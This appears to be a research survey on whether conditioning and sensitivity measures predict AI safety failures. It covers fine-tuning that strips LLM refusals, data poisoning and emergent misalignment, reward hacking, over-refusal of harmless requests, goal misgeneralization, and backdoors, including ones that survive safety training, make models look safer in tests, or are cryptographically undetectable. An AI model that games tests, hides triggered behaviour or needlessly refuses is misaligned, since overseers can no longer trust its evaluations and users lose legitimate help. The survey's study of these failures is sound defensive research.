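| Qwen, all weights | 7.3%, 63.6%, 57.9% | 74.3%, 69.7%, 50.6% |
| Llama, LoRA | 6.2%, 2.4%, 44.8% | 68.6%, 68.2%, 65.3% |

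Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so only the part of a score above 25% reflects ability. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, the original Llama lost 31% of this ability and 74% of its safe answers, while Qwen lost 9% of its ability and 61% of its safe answers. With 5,000 examples, however, Llama lost more of its ability (93%) than of its safe answers (69%). The clearest evidence that refusal is more fragile than ability comes from LoRA fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, which removed 41% of Llama's safe answers but only 8% of its ability.

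Part of the difference arises because the harmless data contain no refusals, so fine-tuning rewards the model for answering every request. This trains directly against refusal but not against knowledge of science or history. The result also depends on the size of the weight change, since the same 100 examples did not harm the original Llama under LoRA.

Guo and colleagues explain the collapse through Fisher curvature, which they measured on 100 harmful prompts paired with refusals and 100 science questions paired with correct answers. Extra refusal training lowered the largest eigenvalue for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers, which should have made refusal much more robust if curvature before fine-tuning predicted fragility. But fine-tuning on 100 examples still made 59.6% of answers unsafe, and in a version with 256 extra refusal examples it made 85.7% unsafe, more than in the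 original model.

The largest eigenvalue rose after fine-tuning, mainly in the last layers. In one block of the final layer, it rose 11.2-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science answers. Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning disrupts a sensitive path from the model's recognition of harm to its output. But they measured the rise only after the behaviour had changed, and they used fixed refusals instead of answers drawn from the model. As with Liew and colleagues' hallucination score, the gradient for a fixed answer scales roughly with $1-p$, where $p$ is the answer's probability. If $p$ falls from 0.99 to about 0.967, the squared gradient grows elevenfold. Much of the increase may therefore reflect that the model had become less likely to refuse, although this wouldn't explain why the middle layers changed in the opposite direction.

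They also copied the internal state after the final layer from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the gap between refusal and compliance logits. But only a normalisation and the conversion to logits follow that state, so copying it would restore nearly the whole gap wherever the damage had occurred. Retraining is better evidence that the model still recognises harmful requests. Ten refusal examples brought unsafe answers back to 0% after the 100-example fine-tuning, and 50 were enough after the 5,000-example version. Coalson and Hong (2026) argue in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* that refusal in many models has a single point of failure, because suppressing one internal feature can disable it.

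### Compressed and noisy models

Quantisation and random noise don't train a model to comply, so they give a fairer comparison between safety and ordinary ability. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied both to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They counted unsafe answers in three ways: with a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark, with the safety model Llama Guard 3, and by checking for standard refusal phrases. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and *activations* are the internal values it computes.

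| Change | Perplexity | Accuracy on 11 tasks | Unsafe: HarmBench | Unsafe: Llama Guard | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 67.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 4-bit weights | 9.0 | 65.3% | 21.0% | 18.3% | 22.8% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 13.9 | 56.0% | 25.7% | 37.0% | 41.3% |
| Strongest weight noise | 20.8 | 59.9% | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| Strongest activation noise | 22.3 | 51.8% | 23.3% | 62.7% | 56.0% |

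With 4-bit weights, accuracy fell by 2.5 points while unsafe answers rose by about 10 points on all three measures, so safety seems more sensitive than accuracy to this change. The strongest weight noise, however, lowered accuracy by 7.8 points and raised the HarmBench figure by only 6 points. On another model, Qwen2-7B, 4-bit weights slightly lowered the HarmBench figure, from 29.7% to 27.7%.

Some safety measures can also exaggerate the damage. Storing both weights and activations in 4 bits raised Qwen2's perplexity from 7.6 to more than 3,000, and the model produced nonsense. The HarmBench classifier counted 0% of its answers as unsafe, but the refusal-phrase check counted 100%, because it treats any answer without a phrase like "I'm sorry" as compliance. The same error probably accounts for some of the increase on Llama under strong activation noise.

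As a remedy, Liu and colleagues reduce the average loss under random weight perturbations. If $v$ is a random vector with independent entries of variance 1, and $\rho$ is a small noise level, the average increase in loss is

$$\mathbb E\,\mathcal L(\theta+\rho v)-\mathcal L(\theta)\;\approx\;\tfrac12\,\rho^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H),$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(H)$, the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries, is also the sum of the curvatures in all perpendicular directions. They first do 100 steps of ordinary safety training and find the layers where noise or quantisation raises the safety loss most. They then take ten steps that change only those layers. Each step compares the loss at $\theta+\beta v$ and $\theta-\beta v$ for random directions $v$, with a small $\beta$, and moves the weights towards the lower loss.

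With 4-bit weights and activations, the HarmBench figure fell from 25.7% to 14.7% after the ordinary training and to 12.3% after the ten extra steps, so most of the reduction came from the ordinary training. The benefit of choosing sensitive layers is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues applied the extra steps to three choices of layers and got models with almost identical perplexity. With 4-bit weights, these models gave unsafe answers to 9.0%, 11.3% and 13.7% of requests, compared with 9.0% without the extra steps. Small accidental changes in the weights may therefore affect the rate of unsafe answers about as much as the intended improvement does.

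### A score computed before fine-tuning

It would be more useful to find fragile models before anyone changes them. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SKIN-DEEP*, propose a score that requires only the model's activations and those of the *base model*, the version without safety and instruction training. For each layer $\ell$, they find the direction $v_\ell$ in which activations vary much more in the aligned model than in the base model. They then compute

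$$\mathrm{score}=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{\ell}{L}\,|d_\ell|\,\big(1-|\cos(v_\ell,r_\ell)|\big).$$

$d_\ell$ is the gap between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts along $v_\ell$, divided by their standard deviation. $r_\ell$ is a reference direction joining the two averages in the full activation space. A high score means late layers separate the prompts along directions far from the reference. The formula contains no derivative with respect to the weights, so the score isn't a condition number, and experiments have to establish its link to fragility.

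Lee and colleagues fine-tuned seven models with LoRA on up to 200 harmless examples and tested them on 50 harmful requests. Of the five models that had been safe beforehand, four complied with every harmful request after training on 200 examples, and the fifth, Gemma-2-9B, complied with 68% on average over three runs. Gemma also had the lowest score, 1.315, compared with 1.468 to 2.285 for the others.

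The score got one result right by ranking Gemma lowest, which a random score would do one time in five. The other four models tied at 100% compliance, so the test can't show whether the score ranks them correctly. Gemma reached full compliance at some smaller training sizes. The printed scores look more like averages over layers than the sum in the formula. If they are averages, summing over layers would put Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, below Gemma, which has 42.

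Lee and colleagues did not fit the formula to fragility data, but they also did not test it on a separate group of models, and they describe the result as an association, not a forecast. Fine-tuning the three models that scored lower than Gemma but were not in the fine-tuning experiment would test the formula. One of them, Mistral-Nemo-12B, scored only 0.160, so it should resist fine-tuning unusually well.

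The fine-tuning results may depend heavily on the training settings and the judge that scores the answers. Lee and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B reached 100% harmful compliance after LoRA training on 200 Alpaca examples. Guo and colleagues also trained it with LoRA on Alpaca, but found 9.1% unsafe answers after 5,000 examples. A difference this large makes it hard to treat any single figure as a measure of the model's fragility. Lee and colleagues' test also counted only harmful compliance, so it can't show whether safety was more fragile than ordinary ability.

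### Conditioning as the speed of training

Conditioning has another meaning in optimisation, where it describes how fast training converges. *Gradient descent* repeatedly moves the weights a small step down the slope of the loss. If the loss is strongly convex, roughly a bowl with a single lowest point $w^*$, then with a suitable step size

$$\|w_t-w^*\|^2\;\le\;\Big(1-\frac1\kappa\Big)^t\,\|w_0-w^*\|^2, \qquad \kappa=\frac{\sigma_{\max}(H)}{\sigma_{\min}(H)}.$$

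With $\kappa = 10$, at most 0.003% of the original squared distance remains after 100 steps. With $\kappa = 1000$, the bound is 90%. The step must be short enough for the steepest direction, so progress is very slow in the flattest one.

Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, try to use this slowness as protection. They want a released model to be hard to fine-tune for a harmful task but easy to fine-tune for its original one. Their theory covers an attacker who keeps the model's features fixed and trains only a linear layer on top. If the features are $X\theta$, with the data in the rows of $X$ and the model's weights in the matrix $\theta$, the Hessian for a squared-error loss is proportional to

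$$\theta^{\mathsf T}X^{\mathsf T}X\,\theta.$$

Both tasks use the same $\theta$, so Zheng and colleagues look for a $\theta$ that gives the harmful data a large condition number and the original data a small one. This is possible only if the two data sets vary most in different directions.

| Model | Harmful task | Its condition number changed by a factor of | Original task's changed by a factor of |
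|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | House sale prices | 18.9 | 0.053 |
| Linear | MNIST digits | 6.3 | 0.149 |
| ResNet18 | Car models | 2.4 | 0.70 |
| Vision transformer | Car models | 7.9 | 0.32 |
| Vision transformer | Countries in photographs | 20.9 | 0.70 |

The method worked in the intended direction every time, but the factor of 2.4 for ResNet18 means that, by this bound, an attacker would need only about 2.4 times as many steps. ResNet18's ordinary accuracy also fell from 68.2% to 62.4% when the harmful task was recognising cars, while the vision transformer's rose slightly. House prices and car models were stand-ins for harmful tasks, and the theory doesn't cover deep networks or attackers who change the features.

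Slow training also doesn't guarantee safety. The bound only limits how slow gradient descent can be, so a large $\kappa$ doesn't force it to be slow. For example, the loss $\tfrac12(100x^2+0.1y^2)$ has $\kappa = 1000$. Starting from $x = y = 1$, one gradient descent step of size 0.01 sets $x$ to zero and removes 99.9% of the loss, while barely changing $y$. If the harmful behaviour depends mostly on the steep direction, the large condition number hardly protects the model.

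*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) adds a *plateau* term, which penalises the model if a small step towards harmful behaviour lowers the harmful loss. Nguyen, Le and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful. The share of harmful responses was 23.9% with ordinary safety training, 20.1% with the condition-number term, 10.4% with the plateau term and 3.7% with both. The plateau term lowers the slope of the harmful loss with respect to the weights, so it is closer to the sensitivity measured elsewhere in numerical analysis than to the speed of convergence.

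The protection wears off with more training. When the fine-tuning data were entirely harmful, the harmful share was 1.0% after 5 passes through the data, 27.5% after 20 and 50.2% after 50. After 100 passes it was 52.5%, close to the 54.9% and 55.8% for two rival defences. Nguyen and colleagues say that the method slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it.

A more fundamental limit is that a condition number depends on the coordinates in which training takes place. Newton's method, which uses the Hessian to rescale each step, reaches the minimum of a quadratic loss in one step for any $\kappa$. Rosati and colleagues similarly prove that an attacker who knows enough about a defence that slows training can restore fast training with only a linear increase in model size. Their result applies to a broad class of such defences, including their own.

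### From training data to behaviour

Changes to the training data also affect behaviour, and curvature works the other way round here. Suppose that new data add a small gradient $\epsilon$ to the loss. The optimum then moves by about

$$\Delta\theta=-H^{-1}\epsilon.$$

A gradient of 0.01 moves the weights by 0.0001 in a direction with curvature 100, but by 1 in a direction with curvature 0.01. The existing data barely constrain the weights in low-curvature directions, so a few new examples can determine them. The old training loss may barely change, even if the model now behaves differently on other prompts.

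In *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning a model on a narrow task causes broad misbehaviour. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, report that training on risky financial advice made a model misaligned on prompts in general. They also describe a harmless parallel from Betley and colleagues, in which GPT-4.1, after learning obsolete bird names, took on the manner of a 19th-century person on unrelated topics.

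Clarke and colleagues' main experiments show that adding harmless data can make poisoned data more effective. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German. A copy of the original model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists from the same model without the German instruction, for users with other names or none, a new copy trained on the combined data answered in German to 72% of prompts mentioning Michael and to none of the control prompts. Training for equally long on the 5,000 lists alone still had no effect, so extra training steps don't explain the result.

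They explain the result with a regression on two features, the number task and the name. Let $t$ and $g$ be how strongly the model links German to the task and to the name. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, training minimises

$$n_p(t+g-1)^2+n_c\,t^2+a\,t^2+c\,g^2.$$

The last two terms are penalties for changing the model. The name is only a small part of the prompt, so linking German to it takes a larger change, and $c$ is much larger than $a$. Setting both derivatives to zero gives $(n_c+a)\,t=c\,g$, and therefore

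$$g=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+n_c)}.$$

With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $g = 0.03$. The model links German almost entirely to the number task, which doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises $g$ to 0.76, because they show that the task alone doesn't call for German.

The poisoned data alone are ill conditioned in the textbook sense. The task and the name always appear together, so the data determine only the sum $t+g$, and without the penalties the condition number is infinite. Adding the 100,000 clean examples lowers it to about 22, if the two features have the same size, and the model learns the backdoor because the problem is now better conditioned. Before the clean data were added, the model seemed safe because the penalty happened to attribute the German to the task.

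Ill conditioning is part of the explanation because it identifies what the data leave undecided, but the condition number alone can't be used to predict how training will decide it. That also depends on the penalties and on the *optimiser*, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, which the regression leaves out. In tests on Gemma-3-4b, the model learned the backdoor with the usual optimiser, AdamW, but not with plain stochastic gradient descent. The regression also doesn't explain why Gemma could learn the backdoor from poisoned lists alone if there were enough of them. Adding 100,000 examples to 5,000 is a large perturbation, so its effect is weaker evidence of sensitivity than the result for Qwen, which started learning the behaviour from about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones, half a percent of the data.

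Calling emergent misalignment "ill conditioned" does not yet explain it. A model could fit bad financial advice by changing its financial answers or by changing its behaviour everywhere, and the training data may not distinguish between the two. This account is plausible. Clarke and colleagues found that when they added a trigger and general instruction data, the misalignment appeared only on prompts with the trigger. But an explanation would require measuring how easily the model can make each kind of change and using this to predict which narrow data sets will cause broad misbehaviour.

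This matters for safety checks because developers often test or filter data in separate batches. In another experiment by Clarke and colleagues, Qwen3-8B was trained on examples of *reward hacking*, or gaming the test instead of doing the task. The instruction in each example was only to get a passing score. When the model was trained on these examples alone, 6.7% of its answers under that instruction were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before this training. When the examples made up 20% of a training set of the same size, and the rest were ordinary answers to similar tasks, the figure was 15.7%. Developers who tested the reward-hacking examples by themselves would have missed most of the effect.

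## Stable but wrong: failures that low sensitivity does not rule out

A language model that refuses every request passes every rewording test, because rewording a request never changes its answer. Likewise, no adversarial perturbation can change the output of an image classifier that labels every picture "cat". Both models are useless, but they are constant functions, so their condition numbers and Lipschitz constants are zero.

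A condition number measures how much a function's output changes when its input changes, without reference to the correct output. Suppose the correct output is $x$ and a network returns $x+5$. Both functions have slope 1 everywhere, so their absolute condition numbers are equal. At $x = 5$, the relative condition number is 1 for the correct function and 0.5 for the network, so the network is better conditioned there despite its error.

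A guaranteed radius also does not show that a label is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, consider a smoothed classifier that gives the same class a probability of 0.75 on every input. With two classes and noise of standard deviation 0.5, the smoothing formula gives every input a radius of 0.34. The radius is a distance to the nearest change in the predicted label, so even a picture that an attacker has already altered can have one. Certified accuracy avoids this problem on a test set, where researchers know the correct labels, but a deployed model's inputs have no labels.

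### When the meaning changes and the output doesn't

An *invariance-based adversarial example* is an input altered so that a careful person would change the label but the network doesn't. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, produced such examples with an ImageNet classifier that can run backwards. It turns each picture into a vector of the same length, uses 1,000 of the entries as logits and doesn't use the rest. They combined the logits of one picture with the unused entries of another and ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second picture, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. The network's error rate was 29.5%, about the same as ResNet18's, so it was not unusually inaccurate.

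Some invariance is unavoidable. The Jacobian of an ImageNet classifier has 1,000 rows and about 150,000 columns, so to first order at least 149,000 independent directions have no effect on the logits. This is harmless if moving along those directions changes only the lighting, but not if it turns a goose into a dog. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) relates sensitivity to a matrix's largest singular value, and invariance to its smallest one and to the directions it sends to zero. The ratio $\sigma_{\max}/\sigma_{\min}$ depends on both extremes, but not on which directions matter for the task. The matrix diag(1, 0.001) has the same ratio whether the task depends on the first coordinate, which it preserves, or the second, which it nearly erases.

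Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that training against small perturbations can make the problem worse. For each of 100 MNIST digits, they found the closest training digit of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations, and moved the original towards it without changing any pixel by more than a fixed limit on a scale from 0 to 1. Forty people then labelled samples of the results. At least 70% of them agreed on a new label for 21 of the digits with a limit of 0.3, and for 37 with a limit of 0.4.

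On the 21 digits, an ordinary network gave the new label a third of the time, while a network adversarially trained at 0.3 never did. The samples are small, but agreement with people also fell as Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against larger perturbations. Even networks trained against perturbations below 0.1 agreed with people less than the ordinary network did.

They also tested a network with a proof that it keeps the correct original label on at least 87% of the test digits under any change of up to 0.4. The network agreed with people on 63% of the 100 digits altered automatically and on 12% of the 50 digits altered by hand. A network that never changed its label would score almost the same, because people's labels changed for 37% and 88% of these digits, respectively. The proof is correct, but it was wrong to assume that a change of up to 0.4 can't turn one digit into another.

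This also weakens the evidence that the task is well conditioned. Yang and colleagues found that the closest MNIST training digits with different labels are 0.737 apart, which suggests that any change below half that distance, about 0.37, is safe. Yet changes of 0.3 were enough to alter what people saw. The distance between pictures with different labels in a data set can therefore be much larger than twice the distance from a picture to the nearest possible one with a different right answer.

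For photographs, the effect of robust training is less clear. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) moved one ImageNet picture towards another in small steps, removing from each step the part that would change the network's confidence. A picture of a goose could become almost indistinguishable from a terrier while the network still classified it as a goose. They then blended each original with pairs of these altered pictures. Across the blends, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had an average confidence of 0.83 in the original class, compared with 0.56 for an ordinary one, but adversarial training lowered a vision transformer's average from 0.68 to 0.59. The altered pictures also got closer to their targets on the ordinary networks. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) reports that the changes a robust ResNet-50 does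 not respond to are easier to interpret, on average, than those an ordinary one does not respond to.

Language models can also be too invariant. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) altered 279 difficult mathematics problems, and every model tested did worse on the substantially changed versions. Some of those versions may be harder, but many errors came from applying a memorised method that no longer suited the problem. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), the best of 11 models solved well-known puzzles almost perfectly but often repeated the familiar solution after the puzzle had changed. Refusals can fail in the same way. According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, safety training can teach a model to refuse harmless requests that share phrases with harmful ones. Such a model may refuse every rewording that keeps the phrase.

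### A wrong rule that fits the training data

A system can also learn a rule that works throughout training and fails elsewhere. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it runs past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, because the agent keeps its skill but pursues the wrong goal.

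If the agent runs past the coin on one level, it will probably do so on nearly identical ones, so small changes to the level don't reveal the problem. The same applies to Liew and colleagues' stubborn hallucinations, which a model repeats in every sample.

Conditioning does describe the training problem here. "Reach the coin" and "run right" earn the same reward on every training level, so the data can't distinguish them, just as Clarke and colleagues' poisoned lists couldn't distinguish the number task from the name. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. But to choose those levels, the designers had to know which two rules the agent might confuse.

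Robust training can even increase a model's reliance on a misleading feature, as Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) prove for linear regression in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*. For example, suppose the right answer is $x_1$, and a background feature $x_2$ equals $x_1$ throughout training. The weights $(1, 0)$ and $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ both fit perfectly. An attacker who can move the input by a distance $\epsilon$ can shift the prediction by up to $\epsilon\|w\|$, which is $\epsilon$ for the first weights and about $0.71\epsilon$ for the second. Robust training therefore favors the second weights, which use the background. If $x_2$ later equals $-x_1$, those weights predict zero whatever the right answer is.

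The result again depends on the norm. If the attacker can instead change each feature by up to $\epsilon$, the output can shift by up to $\epsilon$ under either choice, so neither is more robust. But if the background feature is three times as large ($x_2 = 3x_1$), the weights $(0, \tfrac13)$ reduce the maximum shift to $\epsilon/3$, and the most robust choice ignores $x_1$.

Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks on objects pasted onto new backgrounds, and measured the gap in accuracy between backgrounds from the object's own class and random ones. The gap was larger than for ordinary networks in nine of the ten networks trained against perturbations of limited length, and in five of the ten trained with a limit on the change to each pixel. In one robust ResNet50, random backgrounds cut accuracy by a relative 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary version.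 Robustness to small perturbations therefore doesn't always make a network ignore shortcuts, and a shortcut that is hard to perturb may be useful to a network trained for robustness.

### A trigger that no test contains

A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Suppose that $g$ is an ordinary network and $t(x)$ measures, from 0 to 1, how fully the trigger is present. An attacker can build

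$$f(x) = g(x) + C\,\max\big(0,\ t(x) - 0.9\big).$$

When $t(x)$ is below 0.9, the extra unit is off, so $f$ and $g$ have the same outputs and Jacobians. Every local measurement at such an input, and every average of these measurements, is therefore the same for both networks.

Testing more prompts exposes a failure only if one of them contains its trigger. If the trigger occurs in one prompt in a billion, a test of a million random prompts has a 99.9% chance of missing it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from the worst prompts in a small test to up to a thousand times as many prompts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) can estimate a harmful-output probability of about one in 10,000 for a given prompt from only 500 samples. These methods suit rare failures that occur in ordinary use. But a trigger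 of ten random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about a $10^{-47}$ chance of appearing in a random ten-token string, and its effect may not follow the trend of milder failures.

Safety training may not remove a backdoor either. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes experiments in which Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models. The backdoors survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made the models look safer in tests.

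In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) modify a classifier to check for a digital signature hidden in small details of the input. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature. A dishonest supplier of a loan classifier could then get any application approved by changing a few digits of the amount requested. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can feasibly query the altered classifier and find even one input on which it differs from the original. For two simple kinds of network, they also construct backdoors that no efficient test can detect from the weights, including any sensitivity score that can be computed efficiently.

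The secret can also be a direction in which the network is too insensitive. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) studies networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that maps the input to a lower-dimensional vector. The later layers roughly preserve distances, as a designer who wanted well-conditioned layers might require. The trainer can choose the random matrix together with a secret vector that barely changes the output when added to any input. The weights have almost the same distribution as in an honestly trained network, so the two are hard to tell apart even with unlimited computing power.

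### Measuring error against the intended function

A defender of the framework can point out that it also includes backward error, the smallest change to the input that would make the output correct for the task. When the constant classifier calls a picture of a lorry a cat, its sensitivity is zero but its backward error is very large, because the picture would have to change a great deal before a careful person called it a cat. For the CoinRun agent, the backward error is the distance from the coin to the end of the level.

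The reply works less well for the altered digits. If people now see a 5 and the network still returns 3, undoing the alteration restores an image for which 3 is correct. The backward error is therefore at most 0.3 per pixel, no more than the perturbations the network was trained to ignore. It is nonzero but small, even though the digit people see has changed, because the norm measures only changes in pixel values.

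A better distance would have to put each picture closer to every picture with the same correct label than to any picture with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the task, because with one labelled example of each class, the nearest example would always give the right answer. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead certifies predictions along directions such as colour, texture and background, which it defines with text prompts. It acknowledges that there is no standard numerical measure of semantic change to check these directions against.

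When we can evaluate the intended function, ordinary testing already shows that an answer is wrong, and backward error adds only the distance to the nearest question for which that answer would be correct. The intended function is more useful for choosing training examples. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses it this way through *regret*, the gap between the best possible reward on a level and the agent's own. An agent that runs past the coin has high regret on levels where the coin is elsewhere, so a method that selects high-regret levels will train on these often, even if they are rare. In simple grid worlds, such methods were more robust to goal misgeneralization than training on random levels, though they didn't always find the policy required by the theory. They also need a reward that is correct on every level, and nobody has such a complete specification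 for open-ended requests.

### Worst-case bounds against hidden triggers

A global Lipschitz constant does account for the steep region that the extra unit creates near its trigger, but the available bounds are far too loose to reveal it. An extra slope of 1,000 would not noticeably change a bound that is already 40 orders of magnitude above the measured slopes.

Nor does a backdoor need a steep slope. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) considers a ReLU network without bias terms, so that $f(\alpha x) = \alpha f(x)$ for positive $\alpha$. Suppose that it has learned to give a poisoned example $p$ the score $s > 0$, and that its Lipschitz constant near $p$ is $L$. Adding $\alpha p$ to an ordinary input $x$ then gives

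$$f(x+\alpha p) = \alpha f(p + x/\alpha) \;\ge\; \alpha s - L\|x\|,$$

provided that $\alpha$ is large enough for $p + x/\alpha$ to stay near $p$. With $s = 0.5$, $L = 2$ and $\|x\| = 10$, the score can't be negative once $\alpha$ reaches 40. The trigger size that this bound requires is proportional to $L$, so for the same score a smaller Lipschitz constant near $p$ even helps the attacker. With $L = 1$, $\alpha = 20$ is enough.

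A local guarantee rules out only triggers within its radius, so the defender needs to know how large the trigger might be. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) can sometimes prove that a network has no backdoor, but only for triggers within a stated limit, such as a maximum size. Goldwasser and colleagues show that random noise can neutralise a backdoor under a similar condition, and that an attacker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor to withstand it. In *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021), backdoored networks had the same certified robustness as ordinary ones on clean images, but adding the trigger lowered it by up to 85 percentage points.

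Adversarial training sometimes protects models against backdoors. On the data in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), it cut a backdoor's success rate from 100% to at most 5%. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that the result depends on the perturbations used in training. Spatial perturbations gave notable protection against triggers that cover a patch of the picture. But *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites several studies in which robust models were more vulnerable to backdoors. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a related result for models that score texts. Training them against word swaps made them resist swaps, but had weak, mixed or even harmful effects when attackers inserted new content.

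Sensitivity measures have had some success at finding backdoors that attackers plant through training data. A small trigger can change the output only if some part of the network amplifies it, so *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (2022) looks for channels with unusually high Lipschitz bounds. *MARS* (2025) uses a related bound to identify backdoored models when many participants train a shared network. It notes that the earlier method relies on an observed correlation between the channel bounds and the trigger's effect.

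Backdoors planted by poisoning training data are also easier to find in principle than Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if an attacker installs a trigger rule only through the labels of training examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can recover the rule by running the same training procedure. The defender still needs examples of the trigger, which ordinary tests may not provide.

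The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) needs no such examples. It calculates a statistic from the weights alone, without running the model. This statistic ranked a trigger token first in the whole vocabulary for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. It still found 10 of 12 after the attacker retrained the early layers on clean data to hide the trigger. In eight models trained with a penalty, the trigger still ranked first at one of the places scanned, but another token had the highest score overall.
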